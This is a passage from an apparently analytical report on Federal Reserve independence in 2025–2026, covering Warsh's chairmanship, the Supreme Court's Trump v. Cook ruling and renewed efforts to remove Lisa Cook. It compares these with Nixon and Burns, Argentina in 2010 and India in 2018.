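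The law required the Senate's consent, which Adrian and colleagues count as a component of independence. This allowed Tillis to block the nomination but didn't oblige him to. Tillis wasn't running for re-election, so Trump could do little to punish him. If Republicans had held a majority of four on the committee, his vote alone would not have been enough. And if Powell's term had had two more years to run, there would have been no nomination to hold up. The outcome therefore depended on several lucky circumstances, and anyone designing a similar protection shouldn't count on them.

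Posen's theory predicts that bankers and investors will defend a central bank. Bessent's warning suggests that the Treasury did worry about how they would react, but a judge and a retiring politician forced a retreat.

The Senate confirmed Warsh on 13 May by 54 votes to 45. Treasury & Risk's *Senate confirms Warsh to lead Fed in narrowest ever vote* (2026) reports that only one Democrat supported him. With the investigation closed, the Senate was no longer an obstacle to Trump.

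### Powell stays

Chairs usually leave the Board when their term as chair ends, even if they have years left as governor, but Powell stayed. According to AP (2026), no chair had done so since 1948. At his press conference on 29 April, he said he would remain as a governor "for a period of time, to be determined", and would not leave until the investigation was "well and truly over" (Federal Reserve, *Chair Powell's Press Conference*, 2026). The Justice Department had told the Fed that it would not use an appeal to restart the investigation or send new subpoenas unless the inspector general referred the matter, but Pirro did not rule out reopening it.

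Staying was Powell's choice, but the statute made it possible by giving governors terms separate from the chairmanship. The investigation seems to have backfired, because Powell gave the administration's legal attacks as his reason for staying. Without them, he might well have left and given Trump another seat to fill.

Warsh instead took Miran's seat, Roll Call reported, so Trump replaced one ally with another and didn't gain a vote. Trump told reporters that he didn't care whether Powell stayed, because he had only wanted Warsh to head the Fed.

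Powell's seat matters more than that remark implies. Trump had chosen three of the seven governors (Warsh, Waller and Bowman). A replacement for Powell would have given Trump's appointees a majority, and with it, possibly, power over the Reserve Bank presidents too. No rate decision so far has been close enough for Powell's vote to decide it. His staying matters because of what a majority might have done later, though Trump's appointees don't necessarily vote as he wishes, and Waller has called for higher rates. The stakes will fall somewhat in January 2027, when Trump will need votes from the other party to fill a vacancy because the Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections.

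### Interest rates before and after Warsh

In December 2025, Trump posted that "Anybody that disagrees with me will never be the Fed Chairman!" Warsh testified at his Senate hearing in April 2026 that Trump had never asked him to commit to a rate decision and that he would have refused. Hours earlier, Trump had told CNBC that he would be disappointed if Warsh didn't cut rates immediately. After Warsh took office, Trump said that rates would fall "very quickly", according to NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026).

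They didn't. The statements that the Federal Reserve (2026) published after its meetings, together with press reports, give this record:

| Meeting in 2026 | Chair | Decision | Dissents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Powell | Hold at 3.5 to 3.75% | Miran for a cut; three Reserve Bank presidents against wording that hinted at cuts |
| June | Warsh | Hold | None |
| July | Warsh | Hold | Three Reserve Bank presidents for a rise |
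| September | Warsh | Rise to 3.75 to 4% | None |
| October | Warsh | Hold | Governor Lisa Cook and one Reserve Bank president for a rise |

The September rise was the first since 2023 and came seven weeks before the midterm elections. Carter (2026), in *Trump rips 'hostile' Fed board after interest rate hike but defends Warsh*, reports that Trump attacked the Board but supported Warsh, its chair. Warsh had voted for the rise, as had the other governors Trump chose.

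### Why the Fed didn't cut

The simplest interpretation is that the Fed's insulation from political pressure worked. The president demanded cuts, the committee voted 12 to 0 to raise rates, and nobody lost their job over it. The law protects governors from dismissal over policy, so Warsh could go against the president who appointed him without much risk. In Turkey, by contrast, Ağbal lost his post two days after a rate rise.

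But economic conditions made this an easy test. Consumer prices rose by 3.7% in the year to September. The Fed's preferred index rose by 3.8% in the year to October, or by 3.3% without food and energy. Energy prices were rising because of the Iran war. Unemployment was low, at 4.1%, and the economy was growing quickly. Even a committee that wanted to please the president might have refused to cut rates, because a cut would have been very hard to defend and investors might well have pushed long-term rates up.

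The formula for Turkey's policy rate also gives a rough idea of how strict the Fed was. With a normal rate after inflation of 1%, an inflation target of 2%, and a φ of 1.5, which is a standard value, the rule gives a policy rate of about 5% if inflation is 3.3%, and 5.7% if it is 3.8%. The actual rate was about 3.9%, one to two points below the rule. McCallum found a gap of at least three points for the late 1970s. Central bankers have reasons to depart from such a rule, for example if they expect an energy shock to pass. Still, a committee can raise rates against the president's wishes and remain looser than it would have been without him. Trump clearly didn't get the 1% rate he wanted, which would have been four to five points below the rule.

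Warsh may also simply have agreed with his colleagues. His record on interest rates is mixed. NDTV Profit calls it hawkish, meaning that he tends to favour higher rates, and notes that he worried about inflation even during the financial crisis. But El Cronista's *Kevin Warsh y el fantasma de 2018* (2026) recalls that in 2018 he argued against further rises, though inflation was then close to target, and in 2025, as a candidate for chair, he called for lower rates. By September 2026 the data favoured a rise clearly enough that someone with either set of views could have supported one.

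If the chair hadn't agreed with the rise, he might have voted for it anyway, because a chair who loses a vote looks weak and three Reserve Bank presidents had already dissented in July. A unanimous vote therefore doesn't prove that the chair agreed. On this reading, the committee's structure protected the decision even though the president had chosen its leader, because the president plays no part in selecting the Reserve Bank presidents, who were the first to press for a rise. This is the strongest argument that the law affected interest rates in 2026.

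### The hold before the election

On 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, the Fed left its interest rate unchanged. Cook, whom Trump was trying to dismiss, and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, voted to raise it by a quarter of a percentage point.

An opinion piece in the newspaper Mint praised the decision to hold rates, arguing that a central bank should avoid raising or cutting rates just before an election and that Warsh had earned some trust by talking and acting tough on inflation. Warsh said the September rise was starting to work and the committee wanted more information.

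Others found the decision hard to understand. Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, quotes the economist Laura Ullrich as saying that none of the inflation data had improved since September and that they had got worse. The Business Times' *After Fed's expected hold on rates, Warsh paints sanguine picture* reports that short-term bond yields fell while Warsh was speaking and long-term yields rose. Investors would react like this if they expected him to be slower to raise rates and inflation to last longer as a result, but other factors could also have moved yields that afternoon.

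The Fed has not followed a rule against changing rates just before elections, though such a rule would be sensible. In November 2022 it raised its rate by 0.75 percentage points six days before the midterms. Inflation was nearly 8%, so the Fed had less choice, but the increase still weakens the argument that the election calendar alone required the Fed to hold rates steady.

Waiting had a tiny direct economic effect. On a floating-rate loan of $300,000, a quarter-point increase adds about $750 a year in interest, so a six-week delay saves the borrower about $90. If the hold was a favour to the president, it mattered mainly for what it signalled.

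The minutes partly support the innocent explanation. According to Cohen's *Savers and borrowers face more Fed rate hikes, minutes show*, they record that "most participants" supported the hold while "some" wanted a rise, and that almost all expected to raise rates further. A hold with that much support is unlikely to have been Warsh's private favour to Trump. Committee members could still have supported it to stay out of trouble before the election, which they might sincerely regard as prudence.

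Mint's *Fed officials are chatting up a storm* reported that in late November investors saw a 98% chance of a rate rise at the meeting on 8 and 9 December, so they didn't expect Trump's demands to prevent one. But a rise in December won't show why the Fed waited in October, because a prudent committee and an accommodating one would both raise rates once the election was over. A better test would be a meeting just before an election when the data supported a cut. If the Fed held rates then too, the prudent explanation would look much stronger.

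Cook's vote is just as hard to interpret. Mint's writer thought she was defying Trump, since she had no reputation for favouring high rates. It was her first dissent since joining the Board in 2022. But several colleagues who weren't under attack shared her view, and the inflation figures published afterwards were bad, so she also had an ordinary reason for her vote.

### Calls between the president and the chair

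On 3 December Trump said that Warsh had called him that morning to praise the economy, and added that rates should now come down. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that the two have spoken several times since May, and that Warsh's published calendars omit the earlier calls that Trump revealed. Powell had disclosed several of his meetings with Trump and published accounts of what they discussed. WSOC-TV's *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth* reports that Trump has admitted calling Warsh before interest rate decisions.

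It isn't clear what Trump asked Warsh to do. *Trump Still Has Confidence in Kevin Warsh* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Trump said he told Warsh to back the September rate rise. The Straits Times reports that he said Warsh should have voted against it. Trump may have changed his account after the rise, perhaps to avoid seeming to have lost. If he did tell Warsh to support it, the most impressive act of defiance in 2026 was partly one he had approved.

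None of the laws that protect the Fed's independence prevent such calls. Earlier presidents and chairs also spoke, though not often, and a conversation about the economy can be harmless. But Warsh has mostly stopped signalling the Fed's next decisions in advance, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice if a call changes one. He may have good reasons, since such signals can tie the committee to a forecast that turns out wrong. Still, the September vote, the October hold and the expected rise in December would look the same to outsiders whether the calls had no influence or only a little.

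## The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook and the Supreme Court's ruling

In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, by sending her a letter. He had earlier drafted a letter to dismiss Powell but never sent it. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history. President Biden had appointed Cook in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. In early December 2026 she was still in office, and Trump was again trying to dismiss her.

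### The accusation

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the housing official who had asked Congress to investigate Powell, posted a letter online that accused Cook of mortgage fraud. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Trump called for her resignation less than half an hour later. On 22 August he told reporters he would fire her if she didn't resign, and he fired her on 25 August.

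Pulte accused Cook of claiming two properties as her principal residence when she took out loans in the summer of 2021, before she joined the Fed. She borrowed $203,000 to buy a property in Michigan and, 14 days later, $540,000 for one in Georgia. Lenders often charge less interest on a principal residence, so lying about it can be a crime.

It remains unclear whether Cook lied. She denies it, and NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported in August 2026 that the Justice Department had investigated but not charged her. Her lawyers wrote in 2025 that she may have "erred" in filling out a form, according to CBS News' *Judge grapples with Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook as Fed governor*. They have since argued that her loan application described the Georgia property as a vacation home, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026).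 If the lender knew this, a wrong entry elsewhere in the mortgage documents would look more like carelessness than fraud. The court record doesn't include those documents, so the justices couldn't check either version.

An accusation can also be true and still be a pretext, for example if a government searches only its opponents' mortgages for misconduct. Trump had been demanding lower interest rates for months, and half an hour was hardly enough time to examine the evidence. Replacing Cook would also have given his appointees a majority on the seven-seat Board, since they held two seats and he was about to fill a third.

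In *Letter to Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook Notifying Her of Her Dismissal*, Trump (2025) claimed that the law let him remove Cook "at my discretion, for cause". The Federal Reserve Act says "for cause" but doesn't mention the president's discretion. Government lawyers later made a similar argument in court, that no judge could review his reasons.

### From the dismissal to the ruling

Cook sued three days after the letter. On 9 September Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued a preliminary (interim) injunction requiring Powell and the Board to let Cook continue as governor. Cobb's ruling in *Cook v. Trump* (2025) limits "cause" to an official's behaviour in office, which excluded loans from 2021. Cobb also found that Cook had a constitutional right to notice and a hearing.

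| Date | Event | Days since the dismissal letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 August 2025 | Trump dismisses Cook | 0 |
| 28 August | Cook sues | 3 |
| 9 September | Cobb issues the injunction | 15 |
| 15 September | The appeal court refuses to suspend it | 21 |
| 1 October | The Supreme Court postpones its decision and leaves Cook in office | 37 |
| 21 January 2026 | The Supreme Court hears the case | 149 |
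| 29 June | The Supreme Court rules for Cook | 308 |

The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2025) notes that the appeals court ruled just in time for Cook to attend the September rate meeting. She then took part in seven rate decisions before the Supreme Court ruled. The Supreme Court's delay did her little harm because an injunction kept her in office. Without it, she would have spent ten months out of office even though she won. None of Turkey's dismissed governors had such an injunction.

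The Fed's own conduct also helped Cook. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in his dissent that Powell and the Board had never tried to carry out the dismissal. A Fed chair loyal to the president could have locked Cook out on the first day, and she would then have needed a court to reinstate her rather than keep her in office.

### What the Court decided

The government had asked the Supreme Court for a stay, which would have suspended the injunction. The Court refused, five to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson. No court had yet established the facts, so the ruling was about the legal rules and who should hold the office in the meantime. It left open whether Trump may eventually remove Cook.

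The government argued that the president alone decides whether he has cause, but conceded that a court could intervene if he gave no cause at all. Roberts replied that a court must decide what "cause" means before it can tell whether the president has given one. Courts may therefore review the president's reason.

The government argued that "cause" covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, as long as it wasn't merely a policy disagreement. Cook wanted to limit it to poor performance in office and ineligibility for the post. The Court rejected both definitions and required a "substantial threshold", without saying exactly where it lies. Judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether it shows unfitness or the president just wants a more agreeable replacement. Fraud by someone who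 regulates banks might well meet this test, if the government could prove it.

Roberts explained that the threshold for dismissal has to be high because, if any past misstep were enough, a president would always have a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted. He was describing what economists would call anticipatory compliance. But an undefined threshold only partly solves the problem, since a governor with something awkward in her past can't be sure whether it would justify dismissal.

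The government claimed that courts can't keep a dismissed governor in office while her case continues, and can at most award her back pay later. Roberts answered that a president could then remove a governor for an absurd reason and keep her out for a very long time. He relied on an old rule that courts issuing injunctions couldn't decide who had the right to an office, but could protect the person occupying it until another court decided. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, cited nineteenth-century rulings that such courts had no power over removals. He added that the Supreme Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer. If Thomas had prevailed on this point, a for-cause rule would have given little protection to an official whose case moved slowly, even if the law was clearly on her side.

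The Court ruled on a narrower ground, that Trump gave Cook no proper notice or chance to respond. The Federal Reserve Act doesn't mention either. Roberts took the requirement from a sentence in a 1901 case, repeated in 1903, stating that notice and a hearing are essential when an official has a fixed term. He reasoned that Congress wrote the Act in 1913 with that rule in mind. The president must at least explain the evidence, provide a way to respond and set a deadline. He doesn't have to meet the governor, and an exchange of documents can be enough. The government suggested that Trump's post calling for Cook's resignation was sufficient notice, but Roberts disagreed.

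Thomas reasonably objected that the officials in both old cases lost, and that Congress had explicitly required a hearing in many other statutes. One was the labour relations law it passed in July 1935, a month before it restored the Fed's for-cause rule, which it had accidentally deleted in 1933. But the government had already accepted that a statute implies a hearing if it lists specific causes for removal. That rule comes from the same sentence in the 1901 case, and it is hard to accept one half of that sentence and reject the other.

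Finally, the Court held that the Fed's protection is constitutional because it continues the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. The president appointed only 5 of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton, who designed the First Bank, had warned that even a suspicion of political control could ruin the bank's credit. Thomas objected that those banks had no government powers over anyone, while the Fed's Board can fine banks $1 million a day for breaking reporting rules and ban people from the industry. Roberts replied that the early banks had acted as watchdogs over other banks, and that today's Fed follows the same principle of keeping politics out of monetary policy.

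### Trump v. Slaughter

On the same day, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 without accusing her of misconduct. The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and that the president must be able to dismiss its leaders at will. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect such officials. The ruling ended removal protection for the heads of most independent agencies, which matters for any AI safety evaluator that Congress might want to protect in the same way.

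On paper, Slaughter's statute protected her at least as well as Cook's did. It allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which the Court had earlier called stronger protection than "for cause". Yet in September 2025 the Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of office while it considered her case, and it left Cook in place. Thomas thought the two situations were alike and that Trump should have won both. The outcomes differed because of how the justices saw the two institutions. The wording of the statutes can't explain the difference, because the official with the weaker wording kept her job.

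Justice Amy Coney Barrett criticized this difference. In *Slaughter* the Court announced a rule without exceptions, based largely on history, and in *Cook* it made an exception, also based on history. The Fed's Board enforces laws against private banks, so it seems to do what *Slaughter* reserves for officials under the president's control. Barrett asked whether all of the Fed's regulatory powers are connected closely enough to monetary policy, and whether history might justify exceptions for other agencies too. The majority replied only that it wasn't suggesting that Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy. Barrett also objected that the Court didn't need to decide the question, since the government hadn't contested the Fed's protection and neither side had submitted arguments on it.

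Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wanted to decide it anyway. He wrote that after *Slaughter*, even temporary doubt about the Fed's independence could cause turmoil in the US and world economies, and people might think the president could immediately remove several governors. He also relied on the Fed's history. But Barrett has the better legal argument here, because the economic danger is a reason to want an exception and doesn't show that the Constitution contains one.

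Kavanaugh's concern suggests that financial markets can protect a central bank in court as well as in politics. How investors might react gave at least one justice, whose vote Cook needed, a reason to settle the Fed's status at once, and a court would have that reason with few other agencies.

### How much depended on one vote

If one justice in the majority had changed sides, the Supreme Court would have suspended the injunction, and Cook would have lost her seat while the case continued. The Fed's constitutional protection against removal is more secure than this one-vote margin suggests, because only one of the four dissenters, Thomas, called it unconstitutional. Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, would not have decided the question because the government accepted the protection, and Barrett didn't say how she would decide it.

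The government's lawyer made the case easier for Cook by conceding to the Court that monetary policy has a long tradition of independence from the executive and that a president may not dismiss governors over policy. A later government could withdraw that concession, but it would now have to persuade the Court to abandon a recent precedent.

Alito complained mainly that the Court took more than 280 days to decide an emergency request. Proceedings in the lower courts stopped for nine months, when Cobb might otherwise have established the facts and ruled. Alito's complaint has merit, because although Cook kept her job during the delay, she remained under an accusation that no court had examined and that Trump could use again.

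The majority left Trump free to try again. Cobb's injunction forbade the Board to remove Cook "on the basis of the grounds stated" in Trump's letter. Barrett thought this barred Trump from dismissing Cook for mortgage fraud even after a full trial, so she thought the Court should have suspended the order. Roberts thought it only barred the Board from carrying out that particular letter. Under his reading, Trump may dismiss Cook again if he first gives her notice and a chance to respond, and she may then ask a court to review the new dismissal.

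### The second attempt

The White House renewed its attempt to remove Cook 37 days after the ruling. Central Banking's *Trump renews push to sack Fed governor Lisa Cook* reports that Daniel Scavino, a deputy chief of staff, sent her a letter dated 5 August 2026 that gave her 21 days to respond. The letter described the charge and gave her a way to answer it. According to Semafor's *Trump takes his second swing at Fed's Cook* (2026), Scavino quoted the Court's words about notice. He also wrote that Trump was "considering" her removal, whereas the 2025 letter had made it effective immediately.

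The charge had hardly changed, but its wording was firmer. In 2025 Trump had written that Cook "may have made" false statements, while Scavino wrote that there was sufficient reason to believe she had made them.

In October Trump went further than the Court had required. The White House's *Establishment of a Committee of Inquiry to Investigate Allegations of False Statements* (2026), a presidential memorandum dated 7 October, created a three-member panel. Roberts had mentioned an earlier "committee of inquiry", which President William Howard Taft convened before dismissing two customs officials, as an example of a more elaborate procedure than the law demands.

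The Pulse of NH's *Trump announces committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* names the members:

- Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser
- Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission
- Keith Sonderling, acting director of the Office of Government Ethics, whom Trump has also chosen as labor secretary

All three owe their positions to Trump. The committee is to hold a closed hearing, produce a transcript and written findings, and recommend whether there is cause to remove Cook. She may bring her lawyers and submit evidence and witness statements. CBS News' *Trump creates committee to probe allegations of mortgage fraud* reports that the panel may let Justice Department staff question her. That department has investigated her for a crime, so she has good reason to be careful about answering, even if she is innocent.

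Hassett is the easiest panel member to object to. In August 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), he told reporters that Trump "absolutely" had the authority to fire a governor and that Cook's refusal to take leave suggested she was partisan. The Court didn't say that the people who hear a governor's response must be impartial, and the president, who makes the final decision, had already dismissed her once. But a court may doubt that a hearing gives her a real chance to respond if the panel has already made up its mind.

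The hearing was almost certainly first set for 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. The memorandum, which is the best authority, gives that date, as does The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. The Los Angeles Times gives 6 November, which was Cobb's deadline for the two sides to propose how the lawsuit should proceed, and Ballard Spahr gives 5 December. The White House later postponed the hearing to 14 December because of scheduling conflicts.

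On 3 November officials warned Cook that the committee might draw adverse inferences if she stayed away. Two weeks later her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, announced that she would not attend. According to the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that she had a duty to the Fed to refuse to take part in any proceeding that would undermine its independence. *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that he would reconsider if the White House took Hassett off the panel and changed the rules on disclosing evidence.

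Cook's refusal to attend the hearing is risky, because if a court later finds that it was a fair opportunity, she will have given up the argument that won her the first case. But if she attends, she may lend credibility to a committee that she believes has already decided. When the German article appeared in late November, the White House still planned to hold the hearing on 14 December. By then Cook had voted for a rate rise in October and publicly called for more increases, so the threat had not made her visibly more accommodating.

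The second attempt shows that a victory on procedure gives limited protection, because a government can go back and supply the missing steps, using the same accusation. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Trump renews effort to oust Cook from Federal Reserve Board* (2026) argues that the new attempt can threaten the Fed's independence whether or not the procedure is now adequate. Every governor can see that a president may spend more than a year pursuing one of them over private paperwork. Still, the procedure has helped Cook. She has been able to vote on interest rates since her first dismissal, and the December hearing would come 476 days after it.

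If Trump dismisses her again, a court will probably have to apply the threshold that Roberts left undefined. The government can point to a hearing and written findings, and Roberts said judges should review the president's reasons with some deference. Cook can point out that Trump demanded her resignation within half an hour of the accusation and dismissed her before anyone had heard her side. A committee that meets more than a year later can't change that. The investment bank TD Cowen put Trump's chance of removing her at about 25%, according to *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook*.

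She would also need a new injunction, because Roberts reads the existing one as covering only the August 2025 letter. Trump would have little time to fill the seat before the new Senate meets on 3 January 2027, 20 days after the planned hearing.

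## Other governments that confronted their central banks

Turkey and the United States are famous cases because their presidents attacked the central bank openly and for years, which makes them a poor sample of such conflicts. Few people abroad hear about it when a governor quietly lowers interest rates after a telephone call, or when a president complains for two years and then gives up. Anyone who looks only at the famous cases will therefore overestimate how often a conflict leads to dismissals and lawsuits.

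Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, found that 6% of the central banks in her data came under political pressure in an average quarter from 2010 on. Cuts in legal independence were much rarer, affecting about 1.5% of central banks a year from 2010 to 2012. So governments that press their central bank usually do it without reducing its legal independence. Binder also found that inflation tended to rise after political pressure, even if the bank reportedly resisted. She suggests that the pressure itself damages the bank's credibility, though some banks that reportedly resisted may have given way more than outside analysts could see.

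In the five cases below, one central banker kept his job and may have given in, one won in court and left three weeks later, one resigned before any order came, one finished his term, and one resigned after a public fight that led to a better law. The cases were hand-picked, so they show that each outcome is possible but not how common it is.

### Nixon and Burns, 1971 to 1972

President Nixon never tried to dismiss Arthur Burns, and he didn't change the law. Burns had advised him in the White House before Nixon made him Fed chair in 1970. Nixon blamed his defeat in the 1960 presidential election partly on rising unemployment and didn't want to lose in November 1972 for the same reason.

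Abrams (2006), in *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns*, transcribed conversations that Nixon had secretly recorded. In October 1971 Burns, the Fed chairman, told Nixon that the banks had plenty of money to lend and that the economy would recover. By 10 December Burns was much keener to help. He said that the Fed had cut the discount rate, at which it lends to banks, to 4.5%, partly to tell the rate-setting committee that he wanted "more aggressive steps". Nixon advised him to "kick 'em in the rump a little". Four days later the committee voted unanimously for easier policy, though two members said they were reluctant. The federal funds rate fell from 5.3% in October to 3.4% in mid-February 1972.

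According to Nixon's speechwriter William Safire, Nixon's staff also used the press. They floated a plan to enlarge the Board so that Nixon could appoint a majority, and they planted a false report that Burns wanted a large pay rise. Nixon's budget director, George Shultz, thought it useful to remind Burns that he didn't control appointments to the Board. The for-cause rule doesn't prevent any of these tactics.

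In February 1972 Nixon told Burns that he didn't care what the Fed did in April, because by then it would be too late to affect the economy before the election. Inflation was 3.6% in 1972 and 11.8% in 1974, although the end of price controls and an oil shock contributed to the rise.

Burns may simply have believed in his policy. Unemployment was about 6%, and the government had imposed wage and price controls in August 1971, so he could have expected lower rates to create jobs without causing much inflation. He had called for such controls since May 1970, when Nixon still opposed them, so he doesn't seem to have been just obeying the president. The economist Robert Hetzel argues that Burns didn't regard monetary policy as the root of inflation and blamed other causes, such as trade union power.

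Some evidence suggests that political pressure led Burns to ease policy. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, reports that 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the committee between Burns's appointment and the election favoured tighter policy. After the election, 12 of 17 favoured easier policy. He also cites estimates by Christina and David Romer that in the last quarter of 1971 the Fed eased by more than 1.5 percentage points beyond what economic conditions explained. But a chair with a mistaken theory would also set rates too low and draw dissents from colleagues who wanted tighter policy. The price controls could even explain the timing.

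Abrams concluded in 2006 that we may never know whether Burns acted from pressure or conviction. In *The Political Business Cycle* (2012), Abrams and Butkiewicz were firmer, writing that further tapes showed Nixon manipulating Burns. Both explanations may be true. Nixon chose Burns partly for his loyalty, and a loyal chair who already leans towards lower rates needs only a little pressure. The outcome also fits Lohmann's model, since Burns kept his job and the law stayed intact.

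### Measuring pressure by counting meetings

Drechsel also tried to estimate how such pressure affects prices. He used presidents' daily schedules to identify more than 800 meetings and calls between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had 6. Nixon and Burns met or spoke 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971, compared with an average of about 3 contacts a quarter over the whole period.

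A president may want advice during a recession, so a meeting isn't necessarily pressure. Drechsel therefore put the number of contacts into a statistical model with interest rates, prices, output, government spending and the deficit. The model predicts each series from the past values of all six and attributes what it can't predict to unexpected events, or shocks. He defines a political pressure shock as one that raises the number of contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices. Many estimates fit this definition, so he keeps only those in which pressure explains more of the jump in contacts in late 1971 than all other shocks combined.

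Drechsel estimates that a shock of ten extra contacts in one quarter lowers interest rates by about one percentage point and leaves prices about 4% higher after several years. His main figure is that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises the price level by about 7% over the following decade, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. He gets this by scaling up the shock. Nixon and Burns had 34 contacts in six months, and half of that is 17, or 1.7 times the shock, so the effect on prices is 1.7 × 4%, or 6.8%. Prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so even on this estimate political pressure explains only a modest part of the inflation of the 1970s.

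Drechsel finds no clear effect on output or unemployment. This could mean that presidents get the inflation without the boom they wanted, but his estimates for output are too imprecise to rule out a boom. Bolhuis and colleagues found a temporary boom after governments replaced central bank governors for political reasons.

This study can't show whether Burns gave in to Nixon, because Drechsel assumes that he did. Drechsel also defines the shock as one that raises prices in the first two quarters, so only the later rise is a finding. When he drops the assumption about 1971, the later effect on prices is close to zero and very uncertain. In *Discussion*, her comments on an earlier draft, Handlan (2024) pointed to the many other shocks of the 1970s. One was the end of the dollar's link to gold in August 1971.

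Drechsel has two good replies. When he adds President Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s as a second episode, he gets similar results. When he estimates a general inflation shock for 1971 without using the contacts, its effect on prices soon fades. These checks make the direction of the effect more believable, but the figure of 7% still depends heavily on one interpretation of the Nixon years.

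He attributes the large effect to people noticing the pressure. Pressure raised expected inflation much more than ordinary rate cuts did, and its effect on prices was stronger when he also used newspaper coverage to identify it. If he is right, a rate cut made under secret pressure should cause no more inflation than any other cut of the same size. The market penalty that is supposed to deter governments would then be smallest for private calls, which are also the hardest to prove in court.

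### Argentina, 2010: reinstated and then locked out

Argentina's central bank law let the president dismiss the head of the bank only for misconduct or failure to do his duties, and only after hearing the advice of a congressional committee. In December 2009 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner issued an emergency decree ordering the bank to hand over $6.6 billion of its $48 billion in reserves so that the government could pay its debts. In return the bank would get a treasury note that it couldn't sell. The bank's head, Martín Redrado, didn't carry out the order, and on 7 January 2010 Kirchner dismissed him in a second emergency decree.

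The government's case had some legal basis, because under Argentine law an emergency decree is valid until both chambers of Congress reject it. Eight of the sixteen members of the committee that reviews such decrees signed an opinion, included in Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Orden del Día Nº 117* (2010), arguing that a central banker can't decide for himself whether a law is constitutional and then refuse to obey it. They also cited a warning from the bank's own head of legal affairs that an official who did so could be committing a crime.

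The government's argument for skipping the congressional advice was weaker. It said that Congress was in summer recess, that the advisory committee didn't exist yet and that its advice wasn't binding. Kirchner probably had a better reason than the recess to avoid the committee, because she couldn't count on its chair. The same eight legislators noted that when an earlier president consulted such a committee in 2001, one of his allies chaired it, and that Kirchner had no such support. Americas Quarterly reported that the chair this time would be Vice President Julio Cobos, who had opposed some of her economic policies.

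The first court acted faster than the American courts did for Lisa Cook. According to AP's *Judge blocks bid to fire Argentine bank chief*, Judge María José Sarmiento suspended both decrees the day after the dismissal, and Redrado returned to work immediately. Two weeks later an appeal court kept the reserves frozen but changed the order that had reinstated him. MercoPress' *Argentine courts ratify the freeze on use of Central Bank reserves* (2010) reports that Kirchner could not appoint a new governor until the congressional committee had met. She kept Redrado out of the building without waiting for that meeting. Euromoney's *The end of the Redrado era* (2010) records that police stopped him from entering on 24 January. He resigned on 29 January, and five days later the committee backed his dismissal.

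His term would have ended in September, so he was fighting for only eight more months in office. His successor was Mercedes Marcó del Pont, a long-standing ally of Kirchner who, according to MercoPress' *Kirchner loyalist appointed new Central bank president* (2010), favoured limited autonomy for the bank.

On 1 March Kirchner cancelled the blocked decree and issued new ones that took $4.4 billion for private creditors and $2.2 billion for international lenders. The law firm Marval describes them as a slightly revised version of the same plan. MercoPress (2010) reports that the bank immediately handed over the $4.4 billion, while The Himalayan Times' *Argentina taps $6.5 billion in reserves to pay debt* (2010) says that nearly all the money left that day.

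The courts protected the reserves for about seven weeks and the governor for about two. Their orders applied only to particular decrees, so the president could issue new ones, and by then nobody leading the bank wanted to refuse them. The second attempt to remove Cook relies on a similar gap in the court's order, but she is still in office to contest it.

As Binder recounts, a legal reform two years later, in 2012, added growth and financial stability to the bank's single goal of price stability and made it easier for the government to borrow the reserves. According to La Nación's *Carta orgánica del BCRA*, President Javier Milei was preparing in July 2026 to reverse that reform, which he blames for much of the inflation that followed.

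### India, 2018: a power that nobody had to use

The Reserve Bank of India Act protects a governor much less than Argentina's law did. The government can dismiss the governor without giving a reason. Under section 7, it can also give the bank any direction it considers necessary in the public interest after consulting the governor, and it doesn't have to publish the direction. In autumn 2018, Indian newspapers reported that the finance ministry had started consultations under section 7, which no government was known to have used before.

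With a general election due the following spring, the government wanted the bank to relax lending limits on weak state-owned banks, help finance companies that were short of cash, and transfer more of its reserves to the treasury. Interest rates were a minor part of the dispute. On 26 October Viral Acharya, a deputy governor, opened a speech with the story of Redrado's resignation and warned that markets would eventually punish governments that didn't respect central bank independence. Governor Urjit Patel resigned on 10 December, nine months before his term ended, and gave only personal reasons.

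The government never issued a direction. The threat of one probably contributed to Patel's decision to resign, but he didn't say so, and a resignation for personal reasons leaves a court with nothing to review.

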